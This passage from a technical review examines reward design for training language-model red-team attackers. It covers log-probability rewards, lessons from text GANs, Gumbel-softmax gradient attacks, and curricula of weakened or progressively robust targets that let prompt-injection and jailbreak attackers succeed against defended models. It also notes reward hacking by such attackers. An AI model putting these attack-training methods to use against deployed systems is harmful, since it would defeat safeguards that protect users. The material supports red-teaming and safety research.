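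Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared similar rewards in another setting. They trained 3-billion-parameter models to reason before answering, and the reward was either the probability p that the model then gave to a reference answer or log p. (When p is small, it almost equals −log(1 − p).) They subtracted the average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, which would have scaled up tiny differences between rewards.

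On short mathematics answers, where p was often reasonably large, the two rewards worked about equally well. One model answered 44.2% of test problems correctly after training on p and 43.3% after training on log p. On long proofs, where p is tiny, only training on log p helped. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference proofs, and the same model's perplexity stayed at 3.62 with training on p but fell to 3.04 with training on log p.

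Much of this gain probably came from the second part of the gradient of log p, which directly trains the model to write the reference answer, so the result supports log r less strongly than it appears to. In the proof experiment, the model cut its reasoning from 474 tokens to about 9 and ended up with the same perplexity as a model trained only by imitation. An attacker has no reference answer to imitate, so it would get only the part of the benefit that comes from the reward.

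### What limits the logarithm

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the overall scale of the rewards, so it would also cancel the factor of three that Srivastava and colleagues used. The two formulas even give the same advantages when a group contains only two different scores, but they lead to different updates when it contains more.

| Judge's score r | Advantage from −log(1 − r) | Advantage from log r |
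|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 0.001 | −0.64 | −0.45 |
| 0.01 | −0.43 | +0.45 |
| 0.1 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

Under −log(1 − r), training encourages only the best attack and treats the two worst almost alike. Under log r, it also encourages the second-best attack and discourages the worst much more than the third-best.

Magnifying small scores also magnifies their errors. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds 0.69 to log r, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 1. *RLPR* (2025) describes a related problem with rewards that multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 is a small change, but it makes the product five times larger, so RLPR averages the probabilities instead.

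Using log r resembles using the non-saturating GAN loss, which became unstable because it divided by a tiny, unreliable number. A fixed classifier's errors may be less random but easier to exploit. If irrelevant wording reliably moves a score from 0.0001 to 0.0004, the attacker can learn to elicit that wording. Whether log r helps therefore depends on whether the classifier ranks attempts with near-zero scores sensibly, which few developers are likely to have checked.

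The choice of formula can also change what the attacker is trying to achieve. In theory, both losses lead a GAN to the same solution, but this isn't guaranteed for an attacker whose target gives varied replies. Suppose one attack always scores 0.1, while another scores 0.9 half the time and 0.001 otherwise. The average of −log(1 − r) is 0.11 for the first attack and 1.15 for the second. The average of log r is −2.3 for the first and −3.5 for the second, so log r favours an attack that never really succeeds over one that succeeds half the time.

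### An opponent resembles a discriminator more than a judge does

The GAN comparison fits best when the attacker is trying to fool the classifier itself. With two possible labels, Deng and colleagues' reward equals −log(1 − w), where w is the probability the guardrail assigns to the wrong label. Maximizing this reward is the same as minimizing the GAN generator's saturating loss. If w is 0.001 for one text and 0.002 for another, their rewards differ by only 0.001, whereas with log w as the reward they would differ by 0.69.

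Deng and colleagues also kept training the guardrail, so their setup is more like a GAN than one with a fixed guardrail. But their attacker has to mislead the guardrail while keeping the original label true, rather than imitate a set of real texts. A stronger learning signal would reinforce false wins as readily as real ones.

When the classifier serves as a judge, the attacker's opponent is the target model. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its training to a GAN because the attacker's main reward is a score A and the defender's reward on harmful requests is 1 − A. In that comparison, the defender is the discriminator, and GPT-4.1, the judge that computes A, is neither player. The researchers trained the attacker alone first to keep the defender from dominating, an imbalance that also causes problems in GAN training.

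If the judge and the target are both fixed, neither learns to resist the attacker, so when the attacker stalls, the cause isn't a critic that improved faster than the attacker during training. The part of the GAN problem that remains is that −log(1 − r) is flat when r is low, and a developer can change that formula without retraining the judge or the target.

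## What difference does it make that attacks are written in discrete text?

Because text consists of separate words, an attacker can't learn from a classifier the way an image generator learns from a discriminator. The image generator can improve after a single failed image, since the discriminator's gradient indicates how to change each pixel. A text attacker usually gets only a score for each attempt, so it has to compare several attempts, and it learns nothing if they all score the same. Researchers who tried to build GANs for text met this problem years before automated red teaming. They either used real words and learned from the scores alone, or replaced each word with a blend of words during training so that gradients could reach the generator.

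### Why a slope can't pass through the choice of a word

Suppose the attacker is choosing the last word of a passage, and its vocabulary contains only "walk", "rest" and "read". It gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To draw a word, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 means "walk", one between 0.5 and 0.8 means "rest", and anything higher means "read". If the number is 0.62, the attacker writes "rest".

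Suppose a small change in one of the attacker's parameters raises the probability of "walk" to 0.51. The number 0.62 still selects "rest", so the text and its score stay the same, and the slope is zero. When the probability of "walk" passes 0.62, the word switches and the score jumps. Because the slope is zero everywhere except at such jumps, it gives no indication of which way to adjust the parameter during training.

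The classifier usually does have a slope. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and a program with access to the classifier can compute how small changes in those numbers would affect the score. In a three-word vocabulary, "rest" could be (0, 1, 0), and the slope might show that increasing the first number would raise the score. But a small change in that direction gives something like (0.01, 0.99, 0), which isn't a word. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) notes that real vocabularies probably contain no word that matches such a "slight change".

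Training with only the score loses a lot of information. For a passage of 20 words from this tiny vocabulary, the slope would contain 60 numbers, one for each vocabulary word at each position. The score is a single number that measures how good the passage was, but doesn't show which word to change or what to replace it with.

The classifier's gradient would have to pass through the attacker's word choices to reach the attacker. When the classifier is a judge rather than the opponent, the gradient would also have to pass through the target's word choices, because the target writes its reply one word at a time too.

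The attacker's average score changes smoothly with its word probabilities. If the three words score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the average weighted by those probabilities is 0.37, and moving one percentage point of probability from "rest" to "walk" raises it by 0.005. With three words, training could score them all and compute this slope exactly. With a vocabulary of 5,742 words, the size used in one text-GAN experiment, there are about 10^75 possible texts of 20 words, so training has to estimate the slope from samples using the policy gradient.

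### One score for a whole text

Yu and colleagues were among the first to train a text GAN this way. Their generator wrote a complete text, the discriminator estimated the probability that the text was real, and the generator received that probability as its reward.

It is hard to tell which words produced the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a group of four passages scores 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.62, so their advantages are −0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and +0.45. The first two open with "Hello" and the last two with "Welcome". The advantages add up to −0.30 for the "Hello" passages and +0.30 for the "Welcome" passages, so training makes "Welcome" more likely even though the opening has no effect on the score. Such accidents cancel out over many groups, but until then they add noise, and longer texts add more of it because they contain more irrelevant words.

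SeqGAN uses rollouts to better estimate how much each word contributes to the score. After each word, the generator finishes the text several times, and the average score of the finished texts becomes the reward for that word. If texts that continue from "walk" average 0.3 and texts that continue from "rest" average 0.1, "walk" gets more credit. With ten continuations per word, a 20-word text needs 191 scores instead of one, because each of the first 19 words needs ten and the last word needs only one.

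Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, tried to give the generator richer feedback. A discriminator computes a long list of features before it reduces them to one score. After every word, their system, LeakGAN, passes the features of the unfinished text to the generator. One part of the generator turns them into a goal for the next few words, and another part chooses words that fit the goal.

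Both teams tested their methods on an artificial language. The real text in this language came from a network with random parameters, so the teams could compute the probability that this network would produce each generated text. The table gives the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower numbers are better. Ordinary training here means learning to predict the next word of the real text.

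| Source of the texts | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.04 | 10.41 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 | 10.31 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| The true author | 5.75 | 4.07 |

SeqGAN's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 0.30 to 0.10 when the texts doubled in length, as expected if credit is harder to assign in longer texts. But LeakGAN's advantage grew from 2.0 to 3.2. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry took SeqGAN's poems for human work 54% of the time, compared with 42% for poems from ordinary training and 60% for real poems.

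Guo and colleagues also found that when SeqGAN's discriminator was much stronger than the generator, the rewards became too small to learn from. They replaced each reward with a number based only on its rank in the batch, which keeps the variance constant. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this enlarges tiny differences whether or not they mean anything.

### Why text GANs lost to ordinary training

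Most of these gains disappeared under better measurement. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that the test on the artificial language ignores variety, so a generator that repeats one very likely text gets an excellent score. They lowered the temperature of a model with ordinary training, which makes its word choices more predictable. At a temperature of 0.4, it scored 5.50 on the 20-word test, where lower is better, compared with 7.04 for LeakGAN. Close to zero, it scored 4.58, better than real text from the artificial language, but it wrote practically the same text every time.

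Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, measuring both quality and variety. On news text, ordinary training gave better quality than the GANs at every level of variety. At one setting, the ordinary model's text overlapped more with real news than LeakGAN's (0.32 against 0.27) and was less repetitive (0.41 against 0.51). The team also built its own GAN from the best published ideas and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as the ordinary model, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the GANs' worse results.

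In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tested the kinds of feedback separately and had people rate the generated texts from 1 to 5. They call a single verdict per text too coarse, but their results give little support to finer-grained feedback.

| Training and feedback | Human rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.37 |
| GAN, one score per text | 3.49 |
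| GAN, a score after every word | 3.27 |
| GAN, rollouts | 2.78 |
| GAN, a score after every word and leaked features | 3.22 |

The differences among the top few models are within the margin of error. Semeniuta and colleagues left out LeakGAN's two-part training, so their test doesn't rule out a benefit from the full system. On their preferred automatic measure, the best GAN was the one with the lowest learning rate, which had hardly changed since its ordinary training.

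Caccia and colleagues attribute the poor results of text GANs to the difficulty of adversarial training without a usable gradient. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also tested FM-GAN, which uses a differentiable objective instead of reinforcement learning, and it too did worse than ordinary training. In their own GAN, the variety of the output also fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

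### A critic that is wrong where the generator is heading

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) found another reason for the failures, which also applies to attackers. They sampled a summary-writing model at three temperatures. At zero, it always chose the most likely next word, producing its most typical texts. At one, it sampled words using its usual probabilities. At infinity, it chose words at random. They trained a separate discriminator on each kind of text and a fourth on all three, then tested every discriminator on every kind. The table gives the average probability the discriminators assigned to a text being human-written.

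| Discriminator trained on | Human texts | Most typical texts | Ordinary samples | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical texts | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random words | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The second row describes the discriminator that a normal text GAN would use. It does well on the texts it trained on, scoring human texts 0.79 and the model's ordinary samples 0.23. But it scores the model's most typical texts 0.76, almost as high as human ones. Its training data included few of these typical texts, because ordinary sampling almost always picks at least one unlikely word unless the text is very short.

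This error is especially harmful because the policy gradient makes high-scoring texts more likely. It therefore pushes the generator towards its own most typical texts, which the discriminator misclassifies as human-written. Many applications also output these texts. So the discriminator can be accurate on average and still wrongly score the texts the generator is moving towards.

Scialom and colleagues addressed this by sampling at a low temperature, so that both the generator and the discriminator trained on more typical texts. They reweighted the samples to correct for the change, so a text produced twice as often as normal counted half as much. On a question-writing task, ordinary training scored 19.65 for overlap with human questions, a GAN with normal sampling scored 18.84, and a GAN with a temperature of 0.2 scored 20.23. On summaries, the corresponding scores were 40.37, 36.42 and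 40.74. The gains over ordinary training are small, but they show that a text GAN could beat it even with a yes-or-no reward.

A fixed harm classifier is more exposed to this kind of error than a discriminator, because it never retrains on the attacker's output. Developers also normally measure its accuracy on texts that existed before the attacker trained, which may include few of the kinds of text the attacker comes to produce most often. The cold-sampling remedy is also hard to apply here, because if an attacker's most typical texts all fail, sampling more of them makes success even rarer.

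### Replacing words with blends

The other way round the problem restores the slope. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a different way to draw a word. The computer takes the logarithm of each word's probability, adds a random number g from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and picks the word with the highest total. This produces each word with exactly the right probability. Picking the highest total is still a sudden switch, so they replace it with a softmax, which gives every word a weight:

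weight of word i = exp((log p_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ exp((log p_j + g_j) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much of the weight goes to the word with the highest total. In the three-word example, suppose the random numbers for "walk", "rest" and "read" are 0.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The totals are then −0.59, 0.20 and −1.31, so "rest" has the highest total.

| Temperature τ | "walk" | "rest" | "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
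| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The next model takes this blend as input instead of a word. The weights in the blend change smoothly with the attacker's probabilities, so a program can compute how changing each probability affects the score.

No temperature is ideal. A low one keeps the blend close to a real word but makes the slopes vary widely from draw to draw, while a high one gives steadier slopes that describe a mixture no one could type. A variant called straight-through uses the real word to compute the score and the blend only to compute the slope. It has the same trade-off. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that a lower temperature reduces the variant's bias but raises its variance.

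Gumbel-softmax works well when there are few options. Jang and colleagues trained a network to complete handwritten digits using 20 hidden choices, each among ten options. The loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with the policy gradient, whose variance grows with the number of dimensions. Language models choose among far more options. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied Gumbel noise to a model that reasons about chess, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. With the model's normal probabilities, the most likely token was chosen almost every time, so the samples hardly varied. When the researchers flattened the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the noise largely determined which token was chosen, and the output became incoherent. They got useful variation only by keeping the 20 most likely tokens and flattening the probabilities over those.

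*GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) proposed the method for text GANs as an alternative to the policy gradient. But blends bring back the flat slopes of a confident discriminator. In the three-word example, real words are the corners of a triangle and blends lie inside it, so a discriminator can reject every generated text by checking whether one of the weights is exactly 1. *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017) raises this worry, and *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) warns that a discriminator might learn this check quickly and then give the generator meaningless gradients. This is a case of the perfect discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou described.

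Softer objectives such as the Wasserstein distance make flat slopes less likely, but they don't bring the blends closer to real text. To change one word into another, the generator has to cross the inside of the triangle, which *First Order Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes as far from any real data. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) found a related problem with images made of discrete pixel values, where training on blends produced realistic-looking samples but made the generator worse at modelling the discrete data.

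A fixed harm classifier hasn't learned to reject blends of words, so that problem doesn't arise here. But it was trained on real words, so its scores for blends may not be sensible. Its gradient can also nearly vanish when it is very confident, as a GAN discriminator's can.

### Red teaming with the classifier's slope

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, applied Gumbel-softmax to red teaming. Their target was a language model with 2 billion parameters, and a model of the same size judged its replies. Both were fixed. In the basic method, training adjusts the word probabilities of one short prompt directly:

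1. Gumbel-softmax turns the probabilities into a blended prompt.
2. The target reads it and produces a blended reply, again through Gumbel-softmax.
3. The classifier reads both and gives the probability that the reply is safe.
4. The program works backwards through the classifier and the target to find how each word probability in the prompt affects that number, and adjusts them to lower it.

One variant adds a penalty for unrealistic prompts, another hides the prompt from the classifier, and a third trains a language model to write the prompts. For comparison, Wichers and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, following Perez and colleagues.

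The table gives the share of 200 prompts from each method that were unique and drew an unsafe reply. Its first column uses the classifier from training, and the next two use a separate, larger one. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Training classifier | Separate classifier, prompt and reply | Separate classifier, reply only | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient method | 71% | 33% | 12% | 1.73 |
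| With realism penalty | 94% | 86% | 62% | 2.29 |
| Prompt hidden from the classifier | 24% | 42% | 57% | 1.35 |
| Trained prompt writer | 22% | 20% | 19% | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 5.00 |

The basic method's success rate drops from 71% to 12% when a different classifier judges only the reply, so many of its successes were false positives. Sometimes the prompt triggered the training classifier even though the reply was harmless. Hiding the prompt from the training classifier prevented this, and the variant trained this way did better on the separate classifier than on the training classifier.

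Two variants had far more unique successes than reinforcement learning, but the methods also differed in other ways. Wichers and colleagues ran the first three methods afresh for every prompt, which favours variety, whereas the reinforcement-learning attacker trained once and mostly repeated itself. Doubling its output to 400 prompts raised its unique successes only from 22 to 24. They also ran 500 to 1,000 tuning trials for each gradient method but tried only about 40 settings for reinforcement learning, although each reinforcement-learning run took much longer. The two most comparable methods both train a language model to write prompts. Of these, the gradient method scored 19% on replies alone and reinforcement learning scored 12%, a gap of about two standard errors, but the gradient method's prompts were much less coherent.

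A target with extra safety training better shows what happens when success is rare. When only the reply was judged, 20% of the basic gradient method's prompts succeeded, and none of reinforcement learning's did. This fits the idea that a gradient can guide an attacker that has no successes to compare. But the variant that hid the prompt from the classifier also used the gradient, and only 3% of its prompts succeeded, so the gradient alone doesn't explain the basic method's result.

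The method also needs much more access than a score, because the program has to compute slopes inside both the target and the classifier. It therefore can't use a judge made of hand-written rules or attack a model that is available only through a company's interface. Against a model like that, the attacker would have to learn from scores even if text were continuous. The method fixes the length of the prompt and reply in advance, so Wichers and colleagues expect it to miss failures that appear only in longer replies.

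### What has changed since the text GANs

Early text GANs had to learn how to write. Semeniuta and colleagues found that, without ordinary training first, most GANs trained with real words barely did better than random, because random words almost never form a good sentence. Red-team attackers now start from language models that already write fluently. For example, the attacker in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* started as an existing open-weight model.

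Pretraining has also brought discriminators back into use, and *Right in the Right Way* lists several recent systems that train language models against one. The old results are therefore weak evidence against adversarial training of today's models, though they are still good evidence about the difficulties that come with scores and samples.

Credit assignment is still coarse, since GRPO normally gives every token in a text the same advantage, as in *Think Twice* (2025). *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) attributes unstable training to the mismatch between scoring whole texts or steps and learning token by token, and proposes rewards for individual tokens. Coarse credit assignment probably hinders a fluent attacker less than it did SeqGAN, because the attacker can improve by choosing among strategies it can already use instead of learning to form sentences.

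An attacker can write fluently and still rarely succeed. Scialom and colleagues found that a yes-or-no reward was enough for a generator that already wrote well, but their generator's texts passed for human often enough for it to learn from that reward. An attacker facing a robust target can write thousands of fluent, varied passages that all fail, and a yes-or-no judge will give them all the same score.

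## How can the attacker get a signal when its attacks all fail?

When every attack fails, a developer can score the failures more finely, give the attacker a better start, begin with an easier target, or change how many attempts the attacker makes and which ones it learns from. Most of these remedies work only if the attacker succeeds at least occasionally. If it never does, the best-supported remedy is to train it against easier targets first. Each remedy also changes what the attacker learns, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend.

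### Scoring failures more finely

The simplest remedy is to reward the attacker with the classifier's probability instead of a yes-or-no label. *Red-TTT* (2026), a method for training jailbreak attackers, uses the HarmBench classifier's probability as its main reward, so two replies below the threshold can still earn different rewards. It adds a graded score for how far the reply complied, but refusals earn nothing from this score. If the target refuses every time, the attacker has to learn from whatever small differences remain in the classifier's probability.

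A graded score can help an attacker build on partial success. In experiments described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers began with uniformly low scores, then found a few attempts that partly got past a defence and quickly improved them. But one attacker, rewarded for making the target more likely to produce a chosen phrase, soon learned to raise that likelihood with a trick of wording. Raising the score without achieving the goal is called reward hacking. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports more reward hacking in early tests, where a single detector supplied the reward, than in later tests with a variety of judges.

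Multiplying several scores together makes some kinds of reward hacking harder. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives the attacker's own text a separate reward, which falls to nearly zero if the text abandons the original goal, however fluent it is. This discourages the attacker from switching to an easier goal. But if any score is zero, the product is zero, so an attacker that can't yet stay on the goal gets no credit for improving in other ways.

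In other kinds of reinforcement learning, too, more frequent rewards aren't always better. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that they could lower the success rate. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that they often introduced bias in agents trained to protect computer networks, and that sparse rewards fitted the goal better if the agents received them often enough during training. An attacker facing a robust target usually doesn't receive them often enough.

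Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined the two kinds of reward for mathematics problems. At a lenient threshold, the reward model that produced their graded score accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones. They therefore used a rule-based checker to separate right answers from wrong ones, and used the reward model only to rank answers that had received the same verdict.

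For example, failures might receive rewards from −0.1 to 0.1 and successes from 0.9 to 1.1. Four failures that the reward model scores at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 would receive −0.1, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.1. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 with the combined reward, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

The graded score's narrow range keeps it from outweighing the verdict in groups with both successes and failures. But if every attempt in a group fails and training divides by the group's standard deviation, the division cancels the effect of the narrow range. The update is then as large as one based on real successes, and the graded score alone determines its direction. An attacker that almost always fails would learn mostly from these all-failure groups.

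### Comparing each attempt with the best so far

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) get a graded signal from comparisons. Their attacker writes prompt injections, and a separate language model judges whether each new attempt is more likely to work than the best one so far. The probability it gives becomes part of the reward, so attempts can earn different rewards even when they all fail. The table shows success rates on a set of banking tasks with and without these comparisons, and with and without training the attacker.

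| Version | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Training and comparisons | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training only | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Comparisons only | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

With training, the comparisons added about 2.5 percentage points on the easier target and 11.6 on the harder one. This fits the idea that a graded signal matters more when success is less common. But even the harder target was far from a cold start, since the untrained attacker already succeeded on 17% of the tasks without comparisons.

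Chen and colleagues also tested a model trained to resist prompt injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, while the full method succeeded 22% of the time. That test is closer to a cold start, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

The comparing model isn't given the target's reply, so its verdict is only a prediction of what should work. If it is wrong about the target's weaknesses, the attacker will learn to write attacks that look promising but fail. Chen and colleagues reduce the weight of the comparisons as training progresses, which limits the effect of these errors once some attacks succeed.

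### Giving credit to words and turns

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which message, or which words in it, determined the result. *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) addresses this with an attacker that works on two levels. The upper level picks a general approach for the next message, such as a persona, and the lower level writes the message one token at a time. A guard model scores the target's replies for harm.

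The upper level learns to predict how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring, with later rewards counting for less. A message that gets a harmless reply can therefore still earn credit if conversations that continue from it tend to succeed.

For the lower level, the program hides words in the attacker's message and scores the exchange again. The hidden words get credit equal to the drop in the score. Hiding one word at a time can miss words that have the same effect. Suppose a message scores 0.8, hiding either of two words leaves the score at 0.8, and hiding both lowers it to 0.1. Neither word gets credit alone, but the pair gets 0.7. Belaire and colleagues therefore hide pairs as well as single words. To save computation, they take the pairs only from the words that receive the most attention in the guard model.

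In training, this approach earned higher rewards than spreading the score evenly over the message or giving most of it to the last words. Removing the upper level's guidance cut success within 30 turns against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 97% to 35% on HarmBench. That drop doesn't show how much the credit for earlier turns contributed, because the guidance also supplied hand-written personas that kept the attacker's messages varied.

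The word credits are also biased, because the program rescores the message with the same reply from the target. They show which words affected the guard model's score, but not whether the target would have replied differently without those words.

Neither kind of credit provides much signal when the guard model gives every exchange nearly the same low score, because hiding words then changes the score little and the predicted future rewards hardly differ. Prakash and Buvanesh found the same limit when assigning credit to steps in reasoning.

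### Learning more from rare successes

Training can also give extra weight to the few attacks that work. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the advantage of each success by a factor that grows as successes become rarer. In a group of eight attacks with one success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the advantages sum to roughly zero. A factor of 3 raises the success's advantage to +7.94. The additional 5.29 has the same effect as training the attacker to imitate that one attack.

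Razin and colleagues showed that imitation is fast when success is rare, but here the attacker has very few texts to imitate. One of them may have worked by luck, or may only seem to have worked because the judge misread the reply.

PISmith is also designed to keep attacks varied. Yin, Geng and colleagues found that an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO settled on the wording of its first few successes and then wrote nearly identical attacks, which left it little chance of finding better ones. PISmith therefore rewards the attacker for being less predictable, but only when its variety has fallen below a limit. A constant reward for randomness could turn the attacks into gibberish while successes are still too rare to counteract it.

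They tested each part against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight for successes | 9% |
| Reward for variety | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

Extra weight alone did little, probably because the attacker soon stopped finding new successes. A similar reward for randomness had failed in Razin and colleagues' NarrativeQA experiment, perhaps because random changes produce a correct answer less often than they produce a successful attack.

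Heavier weights can also make training unstable. Prakash and Buvanesh tested a method that rewards a model for getting at least one of several attempts right. The weights this method uses become very large when failure is almost certain. They pushed the model so strongly away from its failed answers that it began repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped the repetition, but the model still solved nothing.

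### Dropping groups without a signal

Another option is to discard the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and keep sampling until the batch contains enough informative ones. Suppose 8 groups out of 100 are informative. The other 92 add nothing to the policy gradient but still count in the batch average. Leaving them out makes the average policy gradient 12.5 times larger without changing its direction. It also removes any contribution from the KL penalty in those groups.

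Filling a batch this way can take many attempts. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs about 100 attempts for each informative group. If the true success rate were zero, the batch would never fill. Tao and colleagues use a milder version for mathematics, giving problems up to twice the normal weight when their graded scores differ widely and as little as half when they barely differ.

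Dropping groups also concentrates training on tasks where the attacker already sometimes succeeds. The attacker may learn a lot about a few weak spots and almost nothing about the requests the target handles best. A developer who wants to test those requests needs another way to get a first success.

### Giving the attacker a better start

Sometimes the attacker itself causes the failures. Language models often refuse to write attacks, or write them in a format that the test can't use. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) first trains the attacker to imitate existing red-teaming conversations, which makes refusals less likely and teaches it the right format. *Learning to Attack and Defend* instead addresses refusals during reinforcement learning, by withholding a reward when the attacker's reasoning shows that it is censoring itself.

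Starting the attacker from examples helps against a robust target only if the examples contain something that occasionally works. It also steers the attacker towards known attacks, which a developer is most likely to have trained the target to resist.

### Practising on a weakened copy

A developer can also make the target easier to attack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, train a copy of the target to be less safe and send every attack to both versions. An attack earns 2 points if both give a harmful reply, 1 if only the copy does, and 0 otherwise. Attacks that work only on the real target earn 0 because the researchers found that this rarely happened.

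The attacker can now learn from attacks that fail against the target, but the point it earns for beating only the copy can mislead it. Suppose one strategy always works on the copy and never on the target, while another works on both 40% of the time and otherwise fails on both. The first earns an average of 1 point per attack. The second earns 2 points when it succeeds, for an average of only 0.8, so training favours the first.

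Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can change which strategy is best, so the choice of copy matters. A copy that is too similar to the target also resists nearly every attack, while one that is too weak is vulnerable to attacks that have little to do with the target's weaknesses. They made a series of progressively weaker copies for each of six targets. The best results came from copies that were clearly weaker than the target but consistent, meaning that attacks that failed on even weaker copies rarely succeeded on them.

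The benefits varied widely. The table shows the average success rate of the 100 best strategies from ordinary reinforcement learning and from the same training with a weakened copy.

| Target | Ordinary training | With a weakened copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 25.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 14.6% |

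A low initial success rate doesn't predict a large gain. The full method also stops an attempt early if it repeats an old strategy or strays from the original request, which saves queries to the target. With both parts, the success rate rose to 48% on Gemma 2 2B and 55% on Vicuna 13B, but stayed at 15% on Llama 3 8B.

### Climbing through a series of targets

A single copy may still be too far from the real target, or too close to it. Yin, Jin and colleagues instead trained an attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. Their work also produced the clearest measurement of a cold start. The attacker planted instructions in material that an AI agent read while working for a user, and made ten attempts at each of the 560 test cases in the AgentDyn benchmark.

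An attack succeeded if the agent completed the injected task, so no harm classifier was involved. The attacker still gets no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are 0, whether they came from a classifier or from a check on what the agent did.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both failed in all 560 cases when trained directly against either of two frontier models. RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model and the real target together. The researchers then trained in stages, using PISmith and the same tasks throughout and changing only the target. In the table, the two frontier models are F1 and F2, and F2 is the more robust.

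| Targets in training | Tested on | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 or F2 only | the same model | 0% | 0% |
| Badly chosen weak model, F1 | F1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Well-chosen weak model, F1 | F1 | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Well-chosen weak model, F1, F2 | F1 | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Well-chosen weak model, F2 | F2 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Well-chosen weak model, F1, F2 | F2 | 18.3% | 45.0% |

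The badly chosen weak model was easy to beat, but F1 blocked nearly all the attacks that had worked on the weak model. Moving from a weak model to a stronger one is therefore not enough. The attacks that work at one stage must sometimes work at the next, because the policy gradient can only reinforce texts that the attacker already writes. With a few successes, some groups contain both successful and failed attacks. Training on these groups makes attacks like the successful ones more common, so later groups are more informative.

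A few successes can be enough for an attacker to learn from. Before the last stage, the researchers paused training and had two attackers make ten attempts against F2 on each of 180 training cases. The attacker that had skipped F1 failed all 1,800 times. The attacker that had trained on F1 succeeded about 34 times (1.9% of attempts), across 11 cases (6.1%). Further training raised its success rate to 45% on the full benchmark.

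The true success rate may have been above zero even though all 1,800 attempts failed. After its stage against F2, the attacker that had skipped F1 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts on the kind of task used in training, so it had evidently learned something, though very little for a whole stage of training.

The attacker trained on all three models had an extra stage, which may explain part of its advantage. But the two series that ended with F1 had the same number of stages and differed only in the first model, and their results were 1.4% and 87.5%. So there is strong evidence that the choice of model matters, although it comes from only a few series and one small attacker.

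Yin, Jin and colleagues turn this into a simple procedure. After each stage, they test the attacker on the available models, then train it against the most robust one it sometimes succeeds against. The test takes much less compute than a stage of training in which the attacker learns nothing. If the attacker never succeeds against any remaining model, the procedure stops, and the developer has to find a better intermediate target.

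### Easier tasks instead of easier targets

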